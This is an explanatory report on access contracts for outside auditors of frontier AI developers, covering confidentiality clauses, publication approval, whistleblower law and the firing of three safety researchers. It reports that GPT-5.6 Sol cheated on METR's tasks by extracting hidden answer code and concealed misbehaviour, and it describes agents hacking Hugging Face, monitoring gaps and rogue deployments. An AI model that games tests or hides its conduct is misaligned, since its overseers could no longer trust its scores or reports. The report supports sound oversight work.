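# Contract terms for outside auditors of AI developers: confidentiality, publication rights and safe harbors

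## Why outside auditors need a contract

In an AI audit, an outside person or body (the *auditor*) conducts a structured examination of a company that builds AI models (the *developer*), or of its models, its safeguards or its claims about them. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of these models (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) on their own servers, together with the training data, test results and incident logs. An outsider needs the developer's permission to see any of this, and the developer attaches conditions. Those conditions make up the access contract, and they determine much of what the public eventually gets to read.

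Outside auditors do several kinds of work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside teams that run their own tests on early versions of a model. For GPT-5, they tested how well it could work unaided on long tasks, plan laboratory biology and attack computer systems, among other things. Other outsiders review the developer's own experiments. Around the launch of its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outsiders to criticise the method, since few organisations beyond the large AI companies could have repeated the experiment. Specialists also try models on tasks from their own field and judge, for instance, how much a model's advice would help a novice in biology.

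A newer arrangement is the *embedded assessment*, in which the auditor's staff work inside the developer's offices and systems for weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such staff can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release, talk to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

The word "audit" may overstate what some of this work can do. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing and verifying is ahead of the science. She writes that developers do not make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper,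 Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out that a public board in the United States holds registered financial auditors to common standards, and the contract fills in the particulars. An AI auditor and a developer have to write most of the rules themselves, so their contract matters more.

### Three kinds of access

With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send inputs to a system and read the outputs. This suits questions such as whether the product that customers use today, with all its filters in place, will give dangerous instructions to someone who disguises the request as fiction. The weights alone would not settle that question, because they don't include the filters that the developer has put around the model. The developer's records would show what its staff tested, which may not be what customers now have. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access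 as the minimum for any audit because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

A clean result from black-box testing proves fairly little, though. Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor finds only the failures that its own questions trigger. A developer that knows the questions in advance can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

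*White-box access* lets an auditor examine a model's weights and the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer, and train the model further. Casper and colleagues illustrate its use with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. To test whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics, an auditor without this access can compare its replies to a self-described conservative and a self-described liberal, but even a thousand matching pairs would not rule out a difference in the next one. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a simple classifier on the model's intermediate values and see whether it can distinguish the two users. If it can't, the model has probably not kept the information it would need to pander. Such methods are imperfect, but they provide better evidence than any number of sample conversations. Further training can also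 show whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove would return after a handful of new examples, which queries alone can't establish.

Even an auditor with the weights usually does not get the training data, and cannot learn from the weights how the company is run. That requires *access to internal records* (documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests), which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. For example, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees to find out whether the company's AI development was speeding up. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified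 tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. It also concluded that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. METR could not have established either point by questioning Claude, Anthropic's model, or by inspecting its weights.

Conversations with staff are another source of nonpublic evidence. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). Employees matter partly because an auditor does not know which documents to ask for. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

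Each kind of access supports different conclusions, so readers need to know what the auditor could see to judge how much to trust a reassuring report. Casper and colleagues make disclosure of access and methods one of their two main recommendations.

### Why deeper access brings stricter terms

Someone who tests a public chatbot learns only what a competitor could learn by buying a subscription. An auditor with white-box access or internal records may learn much more, and developers give several reasons for wanting to control what happens to that information.

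Trade secrets cause open friction over outside audits. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that auditors working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' October 2026 article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the auditors work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

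Secrets can also leak from the auditor's own computers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. Neither incident did much damage, but METR counted both as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that only some METR staff may see.

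Developers also hold material that belongs partly to other people. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that when Anthropic gave METR staff wide access in October 2026, it kept customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models off limits. Some information is also dangerous in itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, partly because malicious actors could use it. OpenAI has let outside teams in biosecurity and cybersecurity test models without the usual safeguards to find out what the models can do, and a criminal could misuse the same access.

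These concerns are reasonable, but the facts a developer most wants to keep secret can be the same facts an auditor needs to judge a risk. Reuters cites a person familiar with past dealings who said that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, Anthropic removed details from METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research because it considered them commercially sensitive and likely to speed up other developers. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, conceded in a letter to a British parliamentary committee that these cuts make METR's work hard for others to verify.

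Developers also have protections other than contracts. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could run the auditor's analyses on its own servers, so that the weights never leave, or host auditors in a secure room, as nuclear facilities host inspectors. Building a secure remote interface for the first option is still an open problem, because some kinds of output would let a skilled user reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. A developer that trusts hundreds of employees with a secret needs a fairly specific reason to withhold it from six auditors under similar obligations.

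Auditors can get deeper access without having less freedom to publish. Reuters describes a three-tier scheme in which auditors with the narrowest access to Anthropic need its approval to publish, while those with more access do not, although Anthropic can still require redactions. Confidentiality and control over publication are separate terms, so a developer can tighten one while loosening the other.

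### The invited route and the uninvited route

An auditor whom the developer invites signs a *confidentiality agreement*, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), promising not to disclose or misuse what it learns. An access agreement, sometimes part of the same document, sets out what the auditor may see, what it may do with it and what it may publish. OpenAI says its outside assessors sign NDAs, and in 2025 it published excerpts from its contracts.

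Other testers use the public product without an invitation from the developer and report what they find. Their contract is the standard terms of service that every customer accepts, which they cannot negotiate. These terms commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which a safety tester may need to make. The tester therefore risks a closed account or, in principle, a lawsuit. Safe harbors address these risks. A *legal safe harbor* is a developer's promise not to take legal action against good-faith testing that follows stated rules. A *technical safe harbor* is a promise not to close the tester's account or cut off access because of such testing.

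The developer does not choose uninvited testers, and they do not have to show it their drafts. But they have only black-box access to released products, unless the developer has published a model's weights. Only auditors who accept the developer's contract can investigate unreleased models, or what the company's staff knew and when.

### What an access contract has to settle

Any such contract raises seven issues, even if the parties don't write a clause for each. The right-hand column shows why an outside reader should care about each one.

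| Term | What the parties must agree | What can go wrong for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, records and employees the auditor may reach, and for how long | The problem lies just outside the area that the auditor examined |
| Secrecy | What counts as confidential, and when the duty ends | The auditor knows of a problem and cannot mention it |
| Publication | Whether the developer can stop a report or only comment on it | An unfavourable report never appears |
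| Redaction | What the developer may remove, and whether the auditor may say so | Conclusions appear without the evidence for them |
| Selection and payment | Who picks the auditor and who bears the cost | The auditor softens its findings in the hope of another invitation |
| Liability | Who pays if information leaks or a test does damage | A small auditor avoids risky tests or blunt statements |
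| Disputes | Who decides when the parties disagree | The developer's decision is final |

An *approval right* lets the developer stop all or part of a report from being published. *Advance review* lets the developer read the report before publication and comment or ask for changes, but not block it. *Redaction* means removing particular information from a report before publication. The *right to disclose limits* lets the auditor say publicly what it could not see or print, and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Auditors who talk to employees may also need an *attestation*, a formal statement in which the developer confirms something the auditor learned informally, so that the auditor can publish it.

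### From informal tests to auditors on the premises

In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. METR later said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either company's model, correcting the many people who had taken the tests for outside oversight. The work was "all under NDA", and METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect release decisions.

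Its access was also limited. OpenAI acknowledged, in an account of the GPT-4 tests that METR quotes, that the testers could not train the model further and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could take in longer texts. The testers also could not have warned the public if they had found something wrong. For both reasons, their involvement gave readers in 2023 little basis for reassurance.

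In May 2024, AI Lab Watch found no sign that METR had received special access to any model since those first tests. That same year, researchers called on developers to adopt safe harbors for uninvited testers, and Casper and colleagues argued for giving invited testers more than black-box access.

By late 2025 Anthropic was sharing internal documents with METR, and OpenAI was letting some auditors read its models' written reasoning. Auditors' access grew more in 2026, after autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate. Reuters reported that they planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits, and got a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. In October six METR employees had office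 space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four auditors. Anthropic had noted in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded auditors should see or how they should report it, so each auditor has had to negotiate its own terms, starting with what it must keep secret.

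## Confidentiality agreements and what they cannot forbid

Most commercial NDAs define what counts as confidential, limit what the recipient may do with it, list exceptions, set an end date, require the return of documents and set out what happens after a breach. Reuters notes that technology companies typically use such terms to stop outside firms from sharing what they learn. The wording of each clause affects what an auditor can later report, whereas an ordinary supplier loses little by agreeing because it has no reason to publish anything.

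Suppose an auditor reads a developer's incident logs and finds that a monitor (a program that watches AI agents for dangerous actions) recorded nothing for three weeks. Whether the auditor may tell anyone depends on the wording of the clauses below.

### The clauses of an NDA

The definition of confidential information has the largest effect. A broad definition covers everything the developer discloses, in writing or in conversation, and anything the auditor infers from it. That would include both the gap in the logs and the auditor's conclusion that the monitoring was unreliable. Reuters saw a contract that can bar auditors from publishing confidential information in their reports without the company's consent. Combined with a broad definition, such a term gives the developer control over nearly the whole report, even without an explicit right to approve it.

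A narrow confidentiality clause lists the categories of information that must stay secret and lets the auditor publish the rest. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can require METR to remove information only if it falls into narrow, predefined categories. Under such terms, METR could probably report a three-week gap in monitoring, but perhaps not how much computing power was used to train a model. A clause can also cover only information that the developer marked as confidential when handing it over. The developer then has to decide what is secret before it knows which facts will look bad in the report.

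A permitted-use clause normally lets the auditor use the information only for the audit. Read strictly, this stops the auditor from drawing on what it learned when it advises a legislature or writes a paper on common monitoring failures, even if it names nobody. A narrower clause would prohibit commercial use and allow safety research.

A contract can let an auditor use material without letting it share that material. Epoch AI, a research institute, wrote 300 advanced mathematics problems for OpenAI as part of FrontierMath, a standard test for AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the institute may run any company's model on the problems and publish the scores. It needs OpenAI's written permission to give anyone else the questions and answers, so people who read the scores cannot check the test itself.

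Under standard exclusions, the auditor can normally repeat what is already public, what it knew beforehand, what it lawfully received from someone else and what it discovered independently. If a newspaper reported the three-week gap, the auditor could cite the newspaper. It might still breach the agreement by confirming the story, because people would learn more from someone who has read the logs than from the article. METR warns its staff that saying they *don't* have access to something also gives information away, since listeners can work out the rest by elimination.

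An exception for independent discovery helps an auditor that uses the public product to find a weakness also shown in the developer's confidential logs. The auditor may have to show that the logs did not lead it to the weakness, which is hard if the same people reviewed the logs and tested the product. Many NDAs also let the recipient comply with a court order, usually after warning the other side.

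Commercial NDAs often run for a few years, and many protect trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. Either term can be too long for an audit, because developers replace their best models within months and a warning about a model loses most of its value once its successor is in use. The duty of confidentiality could instead end when, for example, the model is released or the flaw is fixed. Architecture and training methods might reasonably stay secret for longer, since they carry over from one model to the next.

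The return clause requires the auditor to hand back or destroy what it received. If the clause also covers the auditor's own notes, the auditor can't defend its report when the developer later disputes a finding. A narrower clause would let the auditor keep one secure copy for that purpose. Some audits leave the auditor with nothing to return. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026 on OpenAI-issued computers that never left the company's premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

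If the auditor breaks the agreement, the developer can sue for damages, which a small nonprofit may be unable to pay. The developer can also ask a court for an injunction, an order that could stop a report before it appears. To make an injunction easier to get, NDAs often state that any breach would cause irreparable harm.

Auditors can also face trade secret claims, which do not require a contract. Theft of trade secrets is also a U.S. federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison for an individual and, for an organisation, a fine of up to $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater. But the prosecution must show that the person meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. A researcher who sells a training method to a rival fits that description much better than one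 who publishes a safety finding.

A developer can also punish an auditor without going to court, by not inviting it back, and a narrowly drafted confidentiality agreement does not prevent this. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that auditors know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### When the agreement itself is secret

An NDA can require the parties to hide that they have a deal at all. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's part in the FrontierMath test. It asked before announcing the test in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of announcing its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about the arrangement. Epoch AI accepts part of the blame, because its contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

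Epoch AI was building a test, not auditing a company, but the same clause would do more damage in an audit contract. An auditor could find a serious problem in a model, and the public would not know that an audit had taken place. The public record would then include only the audits that developers were willing to acknowledge. Auditors also have their own reasons for discretion. METR shares the developer's name and the timing of a test only with the researchers directly involved.

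California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), makes it harder to keep an outside audit completely secret. When a large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, releases a new frontier model, it must summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing the model's catastrophic risks. This duty arises on release, so it would not reveal an audit of a model that the company uses only internally.

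### What the law keeps an NDA from silencing

Some laws override a confidentiality agreement. But legislators wrote most US whistleblower law with employees in mind, so an outside auditor has to check whom each provision covers.

| Measure | Does it protect an outside auditor's staff? | Who may receive the information | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Yes, as individuals | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; a court, under seal | A suspected violation of law |
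| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes, as individuals | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission | A possible violation of securities law |
| California SB 53, Labor Code 1107 onward | No, only certain employees of the developer | The state attorney general, federal authorities, some people inside the company | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI transparency act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | No, only the developer's employees and independent contractors | Congress, regulators, law enforcement, some people inside the company | A violation of federal law, or a serious danger the company has not dealt with properly |

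The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 is probably the most useful protection for an auditor. It protects "an individual" from liability under federal and state trade secret law, so it covers a METR researcher as much as an OpenAI employee. It does not obviously protect METR as an organisation. It also applies only when the individual discloses the secret solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and much of what worries auditors does not break the law.

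The three-week gap might qualify in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish and forbids materially false statements about their compliance. If the framework promised continuous monitoring, the gap could be a suspected violation, and the immunity would cover a researcher who reported it to an official in confidence, but not one who told a journalist.

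The act's immunity covers only claims under trade secret law, so a developer could still sue for breach of contract. A court might refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who had reported a crime to the authorities, but the researcher would have to risk a lawsuit to find out. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, which here include individual contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can't collect extra damages or lawyers' fees from that person. An auditor's staff who work at a developer without being its contractors may have no right to this notice, though they still have the immunity.

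Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to impede an individual from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also protects people who aren't employees. In 2024 the SEC penalised J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm over agreements it had asked clients to sign. An auditor who learned that a developer had misled investors about its models' safety could rely on the rule, and this protection will matter more if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. It doesn't cover every safety concern, because a dangerous model doesn't in itself violate securities law.

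The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added whistleblower provisions to the state's Labor Code that are more specific to AI but protect fewer people. The provisions prohibit contracts that prevent a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers. A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department may fall outside that definition, and a METR employee almost certainly does. The danger must also involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

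Large developers must give employees who qualify for whistleblower protection an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation, according to the law firm note Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An outside auditor can only report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, as any member of the public can. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public. That provision does not release the auditor from an NDA.

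A broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is pending in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health, education and labor committee. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which is only a discussion draft, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

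As written, Grassley's bill would not protect auditors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that an auditor's researchers have a contract with their own organisation, not with the developer. Yet they are well placed to notice if a developer reports its test results selectively or misrepresents them to a regulator. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to any person or organisation that a developer has given access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement. They cite the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Lawson v. FMR*, which extended protection under a corporate fraud law to the employees of a public company's contractors.

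Gitau and colleagues also want a stronger rule on NDAs than the bill's. The bill would stop an employer from enforcing an NDA against a person who has already made a protected disclosure. Their rule would forbid employers to discourage disclosure in the first place, as the SEC rule does. This seems right, because an unenforceable NDA can still frighten someone who has not consulted a lawyer.

Developers can open their own reporting channels to auditors without a law requiring it. Anthropic's published policy on breaches of its safety rules seems to cover research partners and evaluation organisations, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports go to the executive in charge of those rules, or to the company's president if they concern that executive, so the channel alerts only the company.

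### Employees who talk to auditors

An auditor's NDA binds the auditor, but an employee who talks to the auditor owes the developer a separate duty of confidentiality and can be fired for breaking it.

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

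Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The three researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

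OpenAI gave quite a different account in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It did not describe the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

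Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it cannot properly publish, and the researchers may only have been doing their jobs. Either way, their former colleagues know that three people lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information and outside contacts, but not what conduct crossed the line. The letter, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Balesni later wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

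Employees' caution about confidentiality can weaken an audit without leaving any sign in the report. A nervous employee may answer the auditor's question but not mention a document that the auditor didn't know to request. The remedy is a rule that staff can apply without guessing. Anthropic's employees, for example, may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for a few categories that Anthropic keeps off limits.

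OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research instead uses a list of approved staff. If anyone else approaches the auditors, the auditors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. Employees on the list probably feel safer, but an employee who is not on it, and who may have the most to say, can't raise a concern with Apollo privately.

### The developers' case, and walls inside the auditor

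Developers argue that confidentiality makes deeper audits possible. A developer that expected every document to appear online would show auditors far less. Because Anthropic cannot publish all of its safety information, it gives auditors deep access and lets them pass on evidence and reasoned conclusions to the public. The argument is good as long as auditors can publish their conclusions.

The harder problem is that a few auditors work for several competing developers. METR, for instance, has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. A researcher who had studied one company's training methods could help a rival just by mentioning that an idea had already failed elsewhere. Returning documents doesn't prevent this, because the researcher remembers what was in them. Reuters reported the fear of this but didn't describe an actual case.

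METR limits how confidential information spreads within its own organisation. It gives each nonpublic model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers on a given evaluation can see the model's answers, and they work in a private copy of METR's code. New staff practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR also logs slips and near-misses, and warns staff about risks such as meeting titles on room displays and bets on public prediction markets.

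These measures deal mainly with accidental leaks, though METR says they also reduce the harm a disloyal insider could do. They can't stop a researcher from carrying knowledge to another project or a new job, and neither can supervision, such as OpenAI's practice of accompanying the METR and Redwood researchers during the monitoring review. The proposed ban on working inside two developers at once would address this concern more directly, but few people have the skills for this work, and those working with one developer would be unavailable to the others.

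Information walls also have a disadvantage for the public. If two developers' monitors share a flaw, only someone who has seen both is likely to notice, and METR's rules keep most of its researchers from seeing either. Staff must also base any comments about developers on public information alone and, outside official communications, avoid sweeping comparisons such as the claim that no company is close to a given capability. The people who know the most about the industry therefore say little about it, and their silence does not mean they found nothing wrong. An NDA could reduce this problem by allowing an auditor to warn a second developer about a shared safety flaw without revealing the first developer's name or technical details.

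## Who controls publication: approval, advance review and notice

An auditor that meets all its confidentiality obligations may still need the developer's permission to publish. Under some terms, the developer writes the only public account of the audit. Under others, the auditor only has to send the developer its report before publishing. The table starts with the arrangement that gives the developer the most control.

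| Arrangement | What the developer can do | What a reader should look for |
|---|---|---|
| The developer writes the public summary | Choose the date, the wording and what to leave out | The auditor's name, and a report of its own to compare |
| The auditor publishes with approval | Hold the report back, make changes the price of consent, or refuse | A statement of what the developer could have blocked and what it changed |
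| The auditor publishes after advance review | Comment and ask for changes | A deadline for comments, and an earlier version or a list of changes |
| The auditor gives notice only | Prepare a reply | Whether the developer could withdraw, or keep facts out, at an earlier stage |

Developers mix these arrangements. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers which terms applied to their outside testers, and OpenAI chose four of seven possible answers. Testers who examined a model after its public release could publish without asking, but they needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from testing before release. In the institute's survey for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI added a fifth answer, that some findings stay internal, and said that some testers prefer this, including the US and UK governments' AI testing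 bodies. Readers therefore can't tell which terms applied if they are told only that "outside experts tested this model".

### The developer writes the summary

Developers usually release a new model with a *system card*, a document describing the model's tests and risks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it prints excerpts from auditors' reports in its system cards and has the final say over what goes in. Sometimes it instead writes its own summary of the findings and shows it to the auditor before release. The auditor can then point out mistakes but can't require OpenAI to include a finding.

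Google DeepMind kept even more of the work in-house when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the outside testers chose their own methods and gave the company their analyses and raw data. Company staff then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. If a tester thought an answer would seriously help someone make a weapon and an employee thought the help was trivial, the public would see the employee's rating.

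Google DeepMind also didn't name those testers. In its 2026 answers it named three that had examined Gemini 3.1 Pro (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis), but it still published only high-level summaries and kept the final say. Naming testers helps a little, because readers can check whether they have published anything themselves. xAI said in 2025 that its outside testers could publish after a company review, but it didn't name them, so nobody could check whether any had.

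The best check on a developer's summary is a separate account by the auditor. OpenAI sought outside recommendations on how to estimate the worst-case dangers of its gpt-oss models, and wrote that it had recorded which ones it adopted and explained why it rejected the rest. METR (2025) published its own list of its recommendations and OpenAI's responses. METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI published none, and told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results, threats and safeguards. Someone who read only OpenAI's account could easily have missed how much the company had left to its own judgment.

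### The auditor publishes with approval

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the evaluation of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model that METR published in June 2026, according to a note at the top of the post.

METR had tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and it trusted neither number.

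METR therefore had to rely partly on material from OpenAI. Other test scores that OpenAI shared helped persuade METR that the model could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported them. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information. The approval right was therefore strongest where readers were least able to check METR's reasoning.

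METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and not try to change the conclusions, and that METR changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone after the review. This is fairly believable, because METR volunteered the less flattering facts in the same footnote and the post describes a model that cheats and conceals misbehavior. But an informal understanding may not hold if a report is really damaging, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It still considered the arrangement a worthwhile way to try out the content of an audit before anyone had to negotiate formal oversight.

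OpenAI's published contract excerpts give OpenAI a broader right over publication than the one METR describes. One excerpt lets the auditor use its work for noncommercial research and publication only if it both discloses nothing confidential and submits the text for OpenAI's written approval. Under that wording, OpenAI could refuse to approve a paper that contained nothing confidential. METR, by contrast, says it could freely publish any part of its evaluation that relied only on information that had become public. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so its contracts probably differ from one auditor to another.

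OpenAI gives two reasons for its reviews, confidentiality and factual accuracy. Accuracy is a good reason to let a developer read a draft, since outsiders do misread internal systems, but a weaker reason to let it refuse consent. For instance, calling a company's monitoring "unreliable" is partly a judgment, and a developer with an approval right could treat its own view as a correction of fact.

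A developer can also get its way without refusing outright, because the auditor wants to publish while the model is still new and the developer can wait. After two or three rounds of comments, an auditor may well give up a sentence it believes in so that the rest can be published. Readers then see a report that the auditor willingly signed, and can't tell that a sentence is missing.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its past evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was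 not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Anthropic keeps the right to approve reports by firms that are new to it, which are in the lowest of its three tiers of access. It wants them to learn how its models work and build a relationship with it first. That is understandable, but an auditor then earns its independence by satisfying the company it audits. Readers should be more cautious about an auditor's first report on Anthropic than about later ones, and should check which terms applied to each.

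### The auditor publishes after advance review

Three contract terms keep an advance review from becoming an approval right: a deadline for comments, a statement that the auditor may publish once the deadline passes, and a statement that the auditor makes the final decision on any change other than an agreed redaction. Without the deadline, a developer can block a report by never finishing its review.

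Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its outside evaluators could publish independently after company review and possible redaction. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are examples of what an auditor can show its readers under such terms. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the section on the danger of AI automating research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It recommends the original version, which judges the section as METR first received it. METR (2026) had also published two versions of an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences between the versions.

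A developer can respond to criticism by fixing its own document. That is a good outcome, but if the auditor then publishes only a review of the corrected document, readers won't learn that the first attempt was weak. Publishing two dated versions shows readers what the developer believed before an outsider objected. It also makes it easier to notice if the auditor softened its language for no apparent reason.

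A developer that can't veto a report can still respond to it publicly. When METR published its November 2026 findings on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied the same day in a long post on X. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work, and promised an analysis by the company. Readers can compare the two accounts, which they can't do when the developer's objections are resolved by changing the draft before publication.

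### Notice only, and the right to withdraw

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents that they use internally. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a process with four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and a wide range of nonpublic information.
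2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company approved which of its nonpublic information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date.

METR told the companies that it was sharing the draft as notice, not for approval. During that week, it made minor edits to correct details or add information that the companies supplied. No company had the right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

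The companies had more power earlier. They could redact or anonymize their own nonpublic information. Until a company approved some of that information for publication, it could also leave the project for any reason without METR telling the public.

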